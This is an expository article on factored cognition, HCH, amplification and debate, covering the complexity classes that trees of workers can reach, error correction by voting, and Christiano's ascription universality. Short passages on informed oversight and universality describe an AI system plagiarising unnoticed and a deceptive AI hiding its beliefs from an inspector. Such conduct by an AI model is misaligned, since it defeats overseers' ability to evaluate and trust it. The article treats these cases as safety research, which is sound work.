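# Factored cognition: can people working in short sessions, joined in a tree, solve problems beyond any one of them?

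## What factored cognition is and what it claims

Factored cognition means splitting a thinking task into many small, mostly independent pieces and giving each to a worker who sees little else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the non-profit research group Ought developed the idea in the second half of the 2010s as a possible part of making AI safe, though people can try it without AI. Whether people working in short sessions can jointly solve problems that none of them could solve alone is still an open question.

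A city council might have to choose between two designs for a public transit system, each a hundred pages long. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how such a question could be broken into smaller ones. With people who have ten minutes each, too little time to read either design, the work would go roughly like this. The first person writes three subquestions without opening the documents: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each? A second person takes the cost question and splits it into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption during building, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. A third takes the construction question and asks what comparable projects cost and how this project differs from them. These questions are small enough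 to answer with a search and a few pages of one design.

Then the answers go back up the tree. Prices of comparable projects become an estimate of construction cost, which is combined with the figures for maintenance and disruption to compare total costs. The person at the top reads three short answers instead of two hundred pages and picks a design. Some of this work is arithmetic and some is value judgement, such as which risks a city should accept. People make the value judgements in small pieces too.

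A node is one worker's session on one piece of the problem (called a workspace in Ought's software). Questions and answers pass between the nodes and connect them in a tree.

Ordinary teams also divide their work, but their members usually know what the team is doing, whereas contributors to factored cognition need not. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes them as people "who don't know the big picture", and each piece of the work has to make sense to them. If the main task is a hard physics problem, a good subquestion is one that a person could answer without having seen the problem, or even without knowing that it involves physics. Standard crowdsourcing can also use workers who know little of the whole task, but an organiser has usually divided it up in advance. In factored cognition, the workers divide the task themselves, and they can even make how to divide it a subquestion, by asking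 "What would be a good approach to this problem?" before asking anyone to carry the approach out.

### The hypothesis, strong and modest

The strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can keep splitting any cognitive task until each piece is self-contained and one person can do it in ten minutes, and that the answers will recombine into a good answer to the whole. The modest form is that this works for some complex tasks, though it takes extra labour and may lower the quality of the result.

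Christiano's wider programme leans towards the strong form. Ajeya Cotra's summary of it, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), lists an even stronger condition. It requires that there be a threshold of general ability above which a person with similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited time and memory can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. It also requires that at least some human experts already be above that threshold.

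Christiano and colleagues rely on a claim that looks much weaker, that a group of helpers can do better than one helper working alone. A gain of ten per cent would be enough, however inefficient the division of labour. But they plan to repeat the step many times, using the improved system as the new helper, and each repetition has to produce another gain. If the gains stop at some level of difficulty, the process stalls there. Assuming a small gain at every step is therefore close to making the strong claim.

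The strong form is hardest to believe for problems that would normally take people months of learning. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook approaches the next exercise with concepts and hunches built up from earlier ones. Workers who each have ten minutes lack that background, and would have to write down, in explicit, shareable pieces, knowledge that the student uses but can't put into words.

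### HCH, the idealised tree

Christiano's idealised version of the tree is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He defined it in 2016 by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), describes an infinite tree of humans in boxes who pass questions to one another and get the answers back instantly.

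In symbols, let H(q, A) be the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult an answerer A. HCH is then an answerer A such that

A(q) = H(q, A) for every question q.

The equation doesn't guarantee that the process stops. If Hugh always passes on his question unchanged, the tree goes down forever and nobody does any work. The equation also doesn't always determine a single answer. If Hugh responds to a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the definition. Both problems go away if Hugh answers whatever he can by himself and otherwise asks only questions smaller than the one he received, in a sense of "smaller" that rules out an endless descent. Every branch then reaches a question that some Hugh answers unaided, and the answers higher up follow one by one. "I could not make progress on this" also counts as an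 answer, and lets the Hugh above try something else.

A tree that someone could actually run must be limited in size, and one way to do this is to limit its depth. Let A₀(q) be Hugh's answer with no help, and let Aₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Aₙ), his answer when he can consult Aₙ. Each step then adds one level of consultation. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses budgets instead. Each node starts with a number of calls it may make and passes part of that number along with each subquestion. When the answer comes back, the node's budget falls only by the number of calls that branch used. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on the number of calls.

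"HCH" therefore names a family of systems, and claims about it mean little until its settings are specified. One setting is who the human is. It could be an untrained crowd worker with ordinary common sense, or someone who has studied a thick manual on how to split questions. In the second case, much of the tree's ability may come from the people who wrote the manual. Another setting is the time allowed per node. Ought used 15 minutes as its working figure but allowed about 90 seconds in most of its early experiments with volunteers, according to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018).

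The size of the tree depends on its depth and the number of subquestions per node, and it grows very fast as the tree gets deeper. Ought asks the reader to imagine working for 15 minutes with 100 assistants, each a copy of the reader with 15 minutes of their own. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the tree contains 1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,101 sessions. That is about 250,000 hours of work, or about 126 working years of 2,000 hours each.

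The thought experiment also assumes that the copies answer instantly. Real helpers take time, and if the clock kept running while a worker waited, the whole tree would have to finish within that worker's 15 minutes. If the clock stopped, the worker could keep thinking without using up any of the 15 minutes. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a new person continue from the notes on the page after each answer.

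Message length is easy to overlook, but a worker who may write ten pages to the next one can pass on a lot of context, which makes the pieces of work less independent than they look. After its first trials, Ought came to favour a character limit, for instance 400 in and out of each node, over a tight time limit, which had made people frantic.

If the length of a question is capped, a list of a million names or a whole novel won't fit in it, so nobody could sort the list or explain why a character in the novel acted as she did. Pointers solve this problem. A pointer is a short reference to a longer text or to another node, which a worker can pass on without reading what it refers to. For example, a worker asked to "Summarise #1", where #1 stands for the novel, can open the pointer and find the opening sentences and another pointer, #2, to the rest. The worker might then ask someone else to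 summarise #2, and combine that summary with a line about the opening, without seeing the later chapters. In Ought's version the text behind a pointer never changes, so no worker can disrupt work elsewhere in the tree by changing it. Every worker can follow the same simple instruction, which is to return whatever is most useful to the person who asked.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a worker sends a question down the tree, gets an answer back, and the exchange ends. In strong HCH, a worker can also send a follow-up message to a node that has already replied, and can give other workers a pointer to that node so they can consult it. Zhu describes strong HCH more liberally, with workers who talk to each other directly and read and write in a shared external memory. Differences in how people use the term have caused a fair amount of confusion. Zhu notes that most people use "HCH" to mean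 the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

The distinction between weak and strong HCH matters most for knowledge that takes time to build up. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle if copies of a person who knows no calculus had to work out how to build a rocket, since what one branch learns reaches other branches only through short answers. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while individual workers carry out steps of a process that none of them understands. This is more a hope than a worked-out design, and Zhu admits to being confused about the details.

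With this extra freedom, a worker could return to one node as often as they like and keep a single helper going for hours, so the task would no longer be in pieces. Part of Ought's design happens to guard against this. No one can save a person's state of mind and restart it later, so different people answer the successive messages to a node, and only what their predecessors wrote down carries over.

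### Why AI researchers cared

Interest in factored cognition came from a problem with training data. A developer can record thousands of ten-minute sessions and train a model to imitate them, but ten years of one person's work would be a single example, and most of the thinking in it would go unrecorded. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn deliberation into data for machine learning was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. Imitation also seemed fairly safe because it keeps a model within the range of known human behaviour, but for the same reason it keeps the model near human ability. Training on rewards for results could take a model further, but someone has to specify the reward, and Cotra warns that a capable system pursuing even an almost correct specification could have disastrous consequences. So in her summary she asks how developers who can safely train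 only imitators of people could still arrive at an AI "much more capable than the best humans".

Christiano's proposed answer was to alternate amplification and distillation. Amplification makes a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker one. In Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) denotes a human who answers a question with access to a model M. Distillation then trains a fast model to imitate the result, and the new model becomes the helper in the next round. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that searched ahead with its own network and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the model's answers are useless at first and the human works alone. Once the model learns the easy answers, the human can combine them into slightly harder ones, which the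 model learns in turn. Each round adds one level to the tree and training compresses it, so nobody ever assembles the whole tree. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human. Pure imitation can then achieve no more than such a team could, which is why the factored cognition hypothesis mattered even to people who did not plan to hire large teams. Christiano and colleagues got the training to work on five algorithmic puzzles, but with a hand-written program in place of the human, and they say this is no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

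### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Claims that a tree could be "superhuman" are hard to compare, because the word can refer to at least four standards:

1. The one-session standard: the tree does better than any participant could in one session. Ought's 100 assistants make this plausible for a great many questions.
2. The ample-time standard: it does better than any participant could with as much time as they wanted. Zhu presents HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would conclude after thinking for arbitrarily long, which would amount to reaching this standard without necessarily passing it.
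3. The best-expert standard: it does better than the best human experts in the field, whoever the participants are. This is the ambition in Cotra's summary.
4. The rival-AI standard: it does better than the strongest AI that developers can train by other means.

Passing the one-session standard is weak evidence that a tree would pass the ample-time standard. If ten people with ten minutes each beat one person with ten minutes, the extra ninety minutes of labour may fully explain the win, so it is fairer to compare them with one person who has a hundred minutes. Whether a tree passes the best-expert standard depends heavily on the task and on who takes part, because a tree of novices may beat every novice in it and still lose to a specialist.

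The rival-AI standard rises as the technology improves, and it matters most for the original purpose. According to Zhu, Christiano's agenda aims for assistants that are both safe and competitive with unaligned alternatives. Developers would have a strong reason not to use a method that produced safe but clearly weaker systems. The standard includes what the systems know as well as how well they perform, and Christiano later tried to define the knowledge requirement precisely with a property he named ascription universality.

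## What a tree of workers can compute, and how errors add up

Which problems a tree of workers can solve depends partly on the people in it and partly on its form (short sessions, short messages and many levels). To study the form separately, theorists replace each person with a simple computer program that never makes mistakes and ask which problems the tree could then solve. In the most generous version of this model, the tree can solve every problem that any computer program can solve. This supports the factored cognition hypothesis less than it seems to, because the proofs assume that someone already has a program for the problem, that the tree can be as large as necessary, and that no worker makes mistakes.

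The size of a tree is easy to calculate. If each node asks b subquestions and the tree has d levels, counting the person at the top as level one, the number of nodes is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 100 and d = 4, this gives the 1,010,101 sessions of Ought's thought experiment. A tree with two subquestions per node grows more slowly, but at 21 levels it has 2,097,151 nodes, and each further level roughly doubles the total. Elapsed time grows far more slowly than labour, because everyone on a level can work at once. With ten-minute sessions and enough people, the 21-level tree would take about three and a half hours to finish and use about 175 working years of labour.

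### P, PSPACE and EXP

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. A problem is in P if some program always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For example, sorting a list is in P.

PSPACE limits memory instead of time. A program's memory may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, but the program can erase and reuse that memory with no limit on running time. Perfect play in a board game with a modest limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE, because a program can try every line of play in turn while storing only the current one.

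EXP allows a program exponential time, meaning a number of steps up to 2 raised to some power of n, and as much memory as it can fill in that time. Chess on an n-by-n board, where a game can last for exponentially many moves, is among the hardest problems in EXP.

P lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXP. A program with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, and it will loop forever if it ever repeats one, so a program that stops must do so within exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P, and most believe that PSPACE does too.

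### How a tree reaches PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is mainly about a different proposal, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The paper replaces the judge with a polynomial-time program and shows that a debate with polynomially many statements can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. It also points out that amplification corresponds to another definition of PSPACE, as the class of problems that recursion to a polynomial depth can solve.

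For a tree, the argument starts from a textbook fact. A polynomial-time program can turn any PSPACE problem into a question about a game. Two players take turns choosing 0 or 1, and after a polynomial number of moves a referee, who is also a polynomial-time program, declares the winner. The answer to the original problem is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win. The tree then works like this:

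1. The worker at the top receives the opening position and the question "Can the first player force a win from here?"
2. A worker whose game is not over writes down the two positions that could come next and asks the same question about each.
3. If it is the first player's turn, the worker answers "yes" when at least one of the two answers is "yes". If it is the opponent's turn, the worker answers "yes" only when both are.
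4. A worker whose game is over applies the referee's rule.

The answers at the bottom are correct because the referee's rule determines them, and each higher level is correct if the level below it is. No worker does anything difficult, and each message contains only the problem and the moves so far. But a game of 40 moves needs 41 levels, or about 2.2 trillion sessions.

A tree of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because one program could visit the nodes one after another and store only the path from the top to the current node. This takes polynomial memory if the depth of the tree and the length of the messages are polynomial.

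Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes, which shows how a tree differs from a debate. To count the primes below 2²⁰, or about a million, a tree can keep halving the range until each worker at the bottom has a single number to test. Each worker higher up adds two counts, which gives the 21-level tree with 2,097,151 nodes. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. Bob points to the half he thinks is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge can check. The debate follows a single path because two strong players choose it, while the tree has to visit every branch but doesn't need strong players. Irving and colleagues see a related advantage for debate, which can work even when no human could find the right subquestion, because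 a trained opponent can find it.

### Weak and strong HCH

Hubinger applied the same kind of analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). In his terms, a training method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes every perfectly trained model answer correctly. His proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The human is a program H that can solve every problem in P and nothing beyond.
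- H can consult the model during training, and this costs H only the time to write the question and read the answer.
- Training and the resulting models can be arbitrarily powerful.
- Training succeeds perfectly, so the model M satisfies the equation that defines HCH: M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.
- H follows a strategy tailored to the problem, and the strategy contains a program that solves the problem and always stops.

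A model that imitates H working alone can solve only problems in P. The results for HCH are lower bounds, so HCH might solve harder problems than the proofs show.

All the proofs use Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an internal state and a head that reads and writes symbols in the cells of a long tape. At each step, the machine follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol, change its state and move the head by at most one cell, depending on its current state and the symbol under the head.

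Hubinger first showed that weak HCH, where workers exchange only questions and answers, accesses PSPACE. Each question contains a full snapshot of a Turing machine: its state, head position and tape contents. The worker carries out one step, asks another worker for the machine's final result from the new snapshot, and passes the reply back up. A worker who sees that the machine has stopped reports the result. Since the machine uses polynomial memory, the snapshot fits in a message of polynomial length. The tree is a single chain of workers, possibly exponentially long.

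A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, and a snapshot of it would no longer fit in a message. A week or so later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger got around this, with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the proof, by having each worker ask about one cell at one moment:

1. The worker at the top calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped, asks what state it is in after that many steps, and reports whether that state means "yes" or "no".
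2. A worker who has to find the state and the symbol under the head after i steps asks three questions about step i − 1: what were the state and the symbol under the head, what was in the cell to its left, and what was in the cell to its right? The machine's table of rules then gives the answer.
3. A worker who has to find the symbol j cells away from the head after i steps asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1, works out which way the head moved, and asks what the same cell contained one step earlier. If the head was on that cell, the worker works out what the machine wrote there.
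4. A worker who gets a question about step 0 reads the answer off the starting tape.

The post's version has two small mistakes that are easy to fix. It starts with an empty tape instead of one containing the text of the problem, and it returns the old symbol for a cell the machine has just overwritten.

The trick works because an enormous number can be written in few digits. The number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31, so even under Ought's limit of 400 characters, a worker could ask about step 2¹⁰⁰ and have plenty of room left for the problem. But for a machine that runs for T steps, the tree has more than 2ᵀ nodes, so 100 steps would take more than 10³⁰ sessions. Nearly all of these are repeats, since there are only about T² different questions, or about 10,000 in this case. A model that had learned the answers, as distillation is supposed to ensure, would have to work out each one only once. But in the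 problems that make EXP hard, T grows exponentially with the length of the question, and so does the number of different questions.

Strong HCH accesses still more problems because its workers can use pointers. Hubinger has them store a Turing machine's tape as a chain of pointers, so each worker sees only the symbol under the head and a short pointer to the rest of the tape on each side. The machine can then use any amount of memory, so strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some program always answers correctly in a finite time, however long.

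### Two questions that automate every program

Ought demonstrated something similar with working software in 2018, when its research engineer Derek Elkins wrote Affable, a command-line program for recursive question-answering. Affable records what a person does at each node and repeats the action when the same situation comes up. It can also export the recorded actions as readable code. In effect, the person writes a program while it runs, adding each piece only when it is needed.

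Elkins tested the system on the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Everything in it is a function. For example, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives, so (λx.x)(λy.y) evaluates to λy.y. Elkins asked the system "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for this expression and for (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), in which a function takes two inputs and returns the first. Ought reported that the actions recorded for these two expressions were enough to automate the evaluation of all others, including exponentiation and programs that never stop. Elkins confirmed this by reading the recorded actions as code.

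Two small examples are enough because an evaluator needs only a few rules, such as how to apply a function and how to look up the value of a variable. Elkins was following the CEK machine, a standard method for evaluating expressions. The two examples together used all of its rules, so Affable no longer needed a person after them.

### Why these results are cheap

Anyone who can follow a rule such as "in state 3, if you see a 1, write a 0 and move left" can take part in running any program. Following such rules takes no judgement or knowledge of the subject. The proofs would still hold if logic gates replaced the people, so they can't show that people are especially good at working in trees.

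The program has to come from outside the tree. Hubinger's definition allows the human to use a different strategy for each problem but doesn't include a way to find it. Elkins already had a program, the CEK machine. The city council choosing between two transit designs has no program for picking the better one. The factored cognition hypothesis is about cases like that, where the workers must come up with the method as well as carry it out.

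For some hard problems a program exists, but the tree needed to run it would be too large. A tree could in principle find any mathematical proof of up to 1,000 characters by having workers check every possible text up to that length. Checking a fully formal proof is routine, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts to check.

Training a model to stand in for the tree doesn't remove this difficulty. Since EXP contains problems outside P, no polynomial-time model can correctly answer every problem in EXP, so the assumption of perfect training can't hold for any model that is practical to run. For debate, theorists have reduced the computation the honest debater needs. The 2018 result allowed the honest debater exponentially many steps to simulate an AI system. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced debates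 in which an honest debater can win with polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

A person also differs from a polynomial-time program in that the program gets more time for longer questions, while a person working in ten-minute sessions gets the same ten minutes for any question. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and Hubinger's results deserve the same caution.

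The proofs do show that short sessions and narrow messages don't by themselves put a low ceiling on what a tree can do. If real trees fail, it will be because people can't find a good way to divide the problem, the tree gets too big, or mistakes add up.

### How errors add up

Suppose each worker makes a mistake 1% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all 1,000 nodes are right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

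Now let three workers answer each question independently and take the majority. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, and if they are wrong with probability ε and all wrong answers agree, this happens with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, so a 1% error rate per worker becomes about 0.03% per node. The chance that all 1,000 nodes are right rises to 74%, and with five workers per node it is 99%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

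| Workers per node | 1,000 nodes, 1% error | 1,000 nodes, 10% error | 1,010,101 nodes, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 74% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 6.5% | 71% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 41% | 99% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 74% | 99.96% |

Correcting independent errors therefore takes few workers per node. Ought's million-session tree has a thousand times as many nodes as the small one, but needs only nine workers per node instead of five to reach 99%. The number of sessions stays this low only if all the workers at a node use the same answers from the nodes below, each already chosen by vote. If each of three workers instead sent out their own subquestions, the number of sessions would triple again at every level.

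Many tasks don't require every node to be right. A bad estimate of one maintenance cost may not change which transit design wins, and a worker higher up may notice an absurd answer and ask again. But voting works only where answers can match. Three good summaries of a chapter will be worded differently, so someone has to judge which of them agree, and that person can be wrong too. On some questions people won't even agree on what a right answer is, as Ought later found with its judges.

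### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the same problem for computers built from parts that sometimes fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, given as lectures in January 1952 and published in 1956, he showed that errors in a long chain of operations make the output depend less and less on the input. If each part in a chain passes on a yes-or-no signal and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the signal is right about 57% of the time after 100 steps, and in the long run it is no better than a coin toss.

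His remedy was to build several copies of a machine, feed them the same input and take the majority of their outputs. Unlike the table above, he assumed that the part which counts the votes also fails, with probability ε. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, the output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated voting can hold the error steady at a low level only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, every signal decays until it is no better than a coin toss, no matter how many rounds of voting the machine uses. Even below 1/6, the final answer can't be more reliable than the last part that handles it, which in a tree would be the person at the top.

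Von Neumann's first full construction roughly tripled the number of parts for each further step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe. His much better second method sends every signal along a bundle of parallel lines and treats it as a "yes" if at least 93% of them are active and as a "no" if at most 7% are. Between operations, extra parts push each bundle back towards agreement. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. This was impractical in 1952, but it showed that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts.

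### When the workers are copies

Von Neumann assumed that each part fails independently of the others, which is also the assumption used in the table. He did so for simplicity, and wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that failures depend on one another. His bundles needed a device that kept shuffling the lines, because otherwise mistakes could reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

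In HCH the assumption fails completely. Exact copies of one person who start in the same state and read the same question will all give the same answer. Asking five of them is no better than asking one, and the chance of getting 1,000 nodes right stays at 0.004%.

Real workers fall in between, but even a small overlap in their mistakes severely limits how much voting can help. Suppose workers are still wrong 1% of the time, but one mistake in ten comes from a misconception they all share. Voting can remove the other nine. The shared mistakes still affect 0.1% of nodes, so the chance of getting all 1,000 right can't exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even with a million votes per node. If workers share half of their mistakes, the limit is below 1%.

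Recruiting different people helps to the extent that they don't share the same education, intuitions and instructions. Even copies of one person can make partly different mistakes if they approach a question differently, for example if one adds up the costs of a design while another adjusts the price of a similar project. Many calls to one language model are much like copies of one person, so they tend to share mistakes too. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied on voting for a puzzle whose steps they had laid out in advance. They also discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, to reduce the errors that several voters might share.

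## Whether a tree can match any other reasoner's knowledge

A tree of workers can carry out any program it is given, but the workers may learn very little from it. Suppose they simulate a room atom by atom, with each worker updating the position of one atom. They end up with a list of positions, but none of them can tell whether anyone is in the room, let alone whether that person is happy.

This is a problem if the tree is meant to supervise another system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who devoted the January 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter to the subject, gives the example of an AI system that learns to write fiction through an overseer's rewards and copies from an existing book. Even an overseer more capable than the system may reward the plagiarism, because it can't search every book to detect it.

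*Informed oversight*, an earlier note on the website Arbital, describes the general difficulty. An overseer wants a system to take actions with high true value, but can only reward them according to its own estimate of that value. If the system knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't, the action with the highest reward may not be the best one. The problem disappears if the overseer knows everything the system knows, because then nothing the system knows is a reason to think that an action with a lower reward is better.

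To compete with other systems, a tree needs the knowledge they have. If a rival system makes good predictions by a method that no team of people could understand, developers who rely on the tree will fall behind. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asked whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He called the property he hoped for "ascription universality" and considered his definition of it preliminary.

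### Beliefs and domination

The definition compares the beliefs of a question-answering system A, such as HCH, with those of an arbitrary computation C. One can find out what A believes by asking it. But C may not answer questions or may give false answers, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to it from the outside.

There are many ways to ascribe beliefs to C. If C is a program that plays chess well, one can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the value of a pawn. If C is a program that outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can say that it knows 113327 is prime. Christiano requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, rather than trying to pick the correct method.

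A method of ascribing beliefs to a program is reasonable if the method doesn't itself do the hard work of finding the answers. In Shah's example, a program that answers "yes" to everything answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say the program knows the theorem is true. Silly ascriptions do little harm, though. If someone said that an addition program has beliefs about what pleases God, A could easily do better, because nothing the program computes makes those beliefs accurate.

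The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better than another. It would be too strict to require A to be more accurate about everything. Even learning a true fact can make a person less accurate about something, as when a doctor hears that a patient has a cough and becomes more confident of flu in a patient who doesn't have it. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. Let E[X] be the observer's estimate of some quantity X, and let E₁[X] and E₂[X] be the estimates of the two systems. Then E₁ dominates E₂ from the observer's point of view if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two systems' beliefs,

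E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, the observer's best estimate of X is what they expect the first system's estimate to be, whatever they learn about the two systems' beliefs.

For example, let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. A tree always puts the chance of rain at 50%. A rival forecaster says 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, and both figures are reliable. Before hearing the rival's forecast, the observer also estimates 50%, so the equation holds. But if the rival says 90%, the observer's estimate rises to 90% while the tree's stays at 50%. The tree is right on average, but it doesn't dominate the rival, because the rival knows something it doesn't. It would dominate if it had seen the rival's evidence and changed its forecast accordingly.

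Information is "suitable" if, roughly, it is simple to state and a finite number of approximate estimates could establish it. One reason for this restriction is to avoid paradoxes when X is a fact about what one of the systems will answer.

No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems, with a system A[C] for each computation C, whose resources grow with the complexity of C. The family is ascription universal if every A[C] dominates its C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown.

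In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and a perfect optimiser may find the most informative advice for the workers. In the practical version, A[C] can also inspect C, including, for instance, the data and training process that produced a neural network. Christiano thought that none of his practical suggestions was plausibly universal without an additional mechanism, and that even the idealised ones would fail if the people in them had to handle arbitrarily complex inputs.

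### The observer's point of view

Domination depends on the observer. If the observer knows a fact that the tree doesn't, they won't defer to the tree about it. Christiano says that a debate with himself as judge might be universal from his own perspective, but one with Alice as judge can't be unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Taken literally, this requirement means the tree would have to know even a random number that the observer has just thought of.

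One commenter under the post suggested relaxing the requirement: after hearing the tree's estimate of X, the observer shouldn't change their mind on learning more about the two systems' beliefs. A reply showed that this fails too. Suppose the observer has secretly chosen one of two sealed boxes, and X is the amount of money in it. The tree knows how much is in each box but not which one the observer chose, so its estimate of X is an average of the two amounts. If the observer then learns what the tree believes about the chosen box, the observer's estimate still changes.

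The dependence on an observer creates a difficulty for factored cognition. Short messages protect workers from confusing or manipulative text, but they also prevent workers from doing anything that requires seeing a lot of material at once. An editor might recognise an author's style after twenty pages but not after 400 characters. If the observer can read twenty pages, a tree with short messages may fail to be universal because it lacks that skill. Christiano proposes judging the tree from an impoverished perspective that also lacks the skill, but then someone has to show that this perspective is good enough to rely on. In the comments he compared it to learning that "if you didn't know much chemistry", you would expect an AI system to have good results. He thought this should be fairly reassuring, even though the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have foreseen.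 He also regarded the dependence on an observer as a flaw that a better definition would remove, probably by defining justified belief directly, which philosophers have long tried to do without enough success for his purposes.

Trusting the tree also doesn't guarantee that the tree is right. Christiano argues that trust is enough for his purpose, because a technique that removes our reasons to expect a disaster has dealt with the worry that motivated the work. This is reasonable up to a point, since the observer must keep trusting the tree whatever they learn about the two systems' beliefs. But Shah points out that an observer could meet the condition by trusting a tree whose arguments are persuasive and wrong.

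### Two definitions

Christiano's definition of universality compares what two systems know. Some of the confusion about the term comes from a second definition, in Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), under which a system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This second definition tests a single system's honesty.

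A question posted in October 2019, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, shows how much the two definitions differ. A streetlight that comes on in the dark has, in effect, one belief, and it passes Hubinger's test because it displays that belief openly, but it would be useless as an overseer. The person who asked the question guessed that Hubinger's definition describes the computation being dominated, since it is easy to know as much as a system that hides nothing.

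Christiano had already commented under *Nuances with ascription universality* that Hubinger's definition was "a bit different" from his own and probably better in the long run, though harder to use in some of his arguments.

Hubinger's main point was about where to look for hidden beliefs. If a deceptive AI system were replaced with a table listing the answer it would give to every question, an inspector would find no hidden beliefs in the table, because it does no thinking, yet its answers would be just as deceptive. Training could produce something similar in a real system, particularly when a powerful system trains a simpler one. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate and that the overseer should instead try to dominate the process that produced it. Seeing everything inside a finished model might therefore not be enough.

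### Four kinds of reasoning to match

*Towards formalizing universality* works through four cases to show what a universal tree would have to do. In the first three, C searches programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then uses f to answer new ones. People have good reason to trust f because of its record, so the tree can't ignore what f implies.

In the easiest case, f makes short deductions from a list of rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The tree can follow the deductions and check how well the rules explain the past data. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the rules are true. If a rule starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and makes the data 10,000 times more likely than they would be otherwise, its odds become 10 to 1. Once the tree accepts the rules, it can make the same deductions as f.

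In the second case, f predicts events by simulating them physically, perhaps atom by atom. The tree can confirm in the same way that the physics is accurate, but if the room contains Alice and Bob, it also has to recover facts about them from the atoms. It would search for a "bridging hypothesis", a rule that translates arrangements of atoms into statements about people. A good bridging hypothesis should explain many things at once, such as why a certain cluster of atoms behaves as a person would. Christiano hopes that finding one won't be much harder than finding f was, because f must already contain part of the translation to answer questions about people.

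The third case is a deliberately alien method of predicting whether the stock market will rise. The program f fills in a large table of numbers. Someone who knew what the table meant would see that each row and column stands for a proposition, and that entry (i, j) is the probability that propositions i and j are both true. Entry (0, 0) is the probability that the market rises. The table has to satisfy constraints that follow from this meaning. For instance, if i and j together imply k, entry (i, j) can't be larger than entry (i, k), and the expected square of any weighted sum of the propositions can't be negative. From the tables that satisfy the constraints, f chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries.

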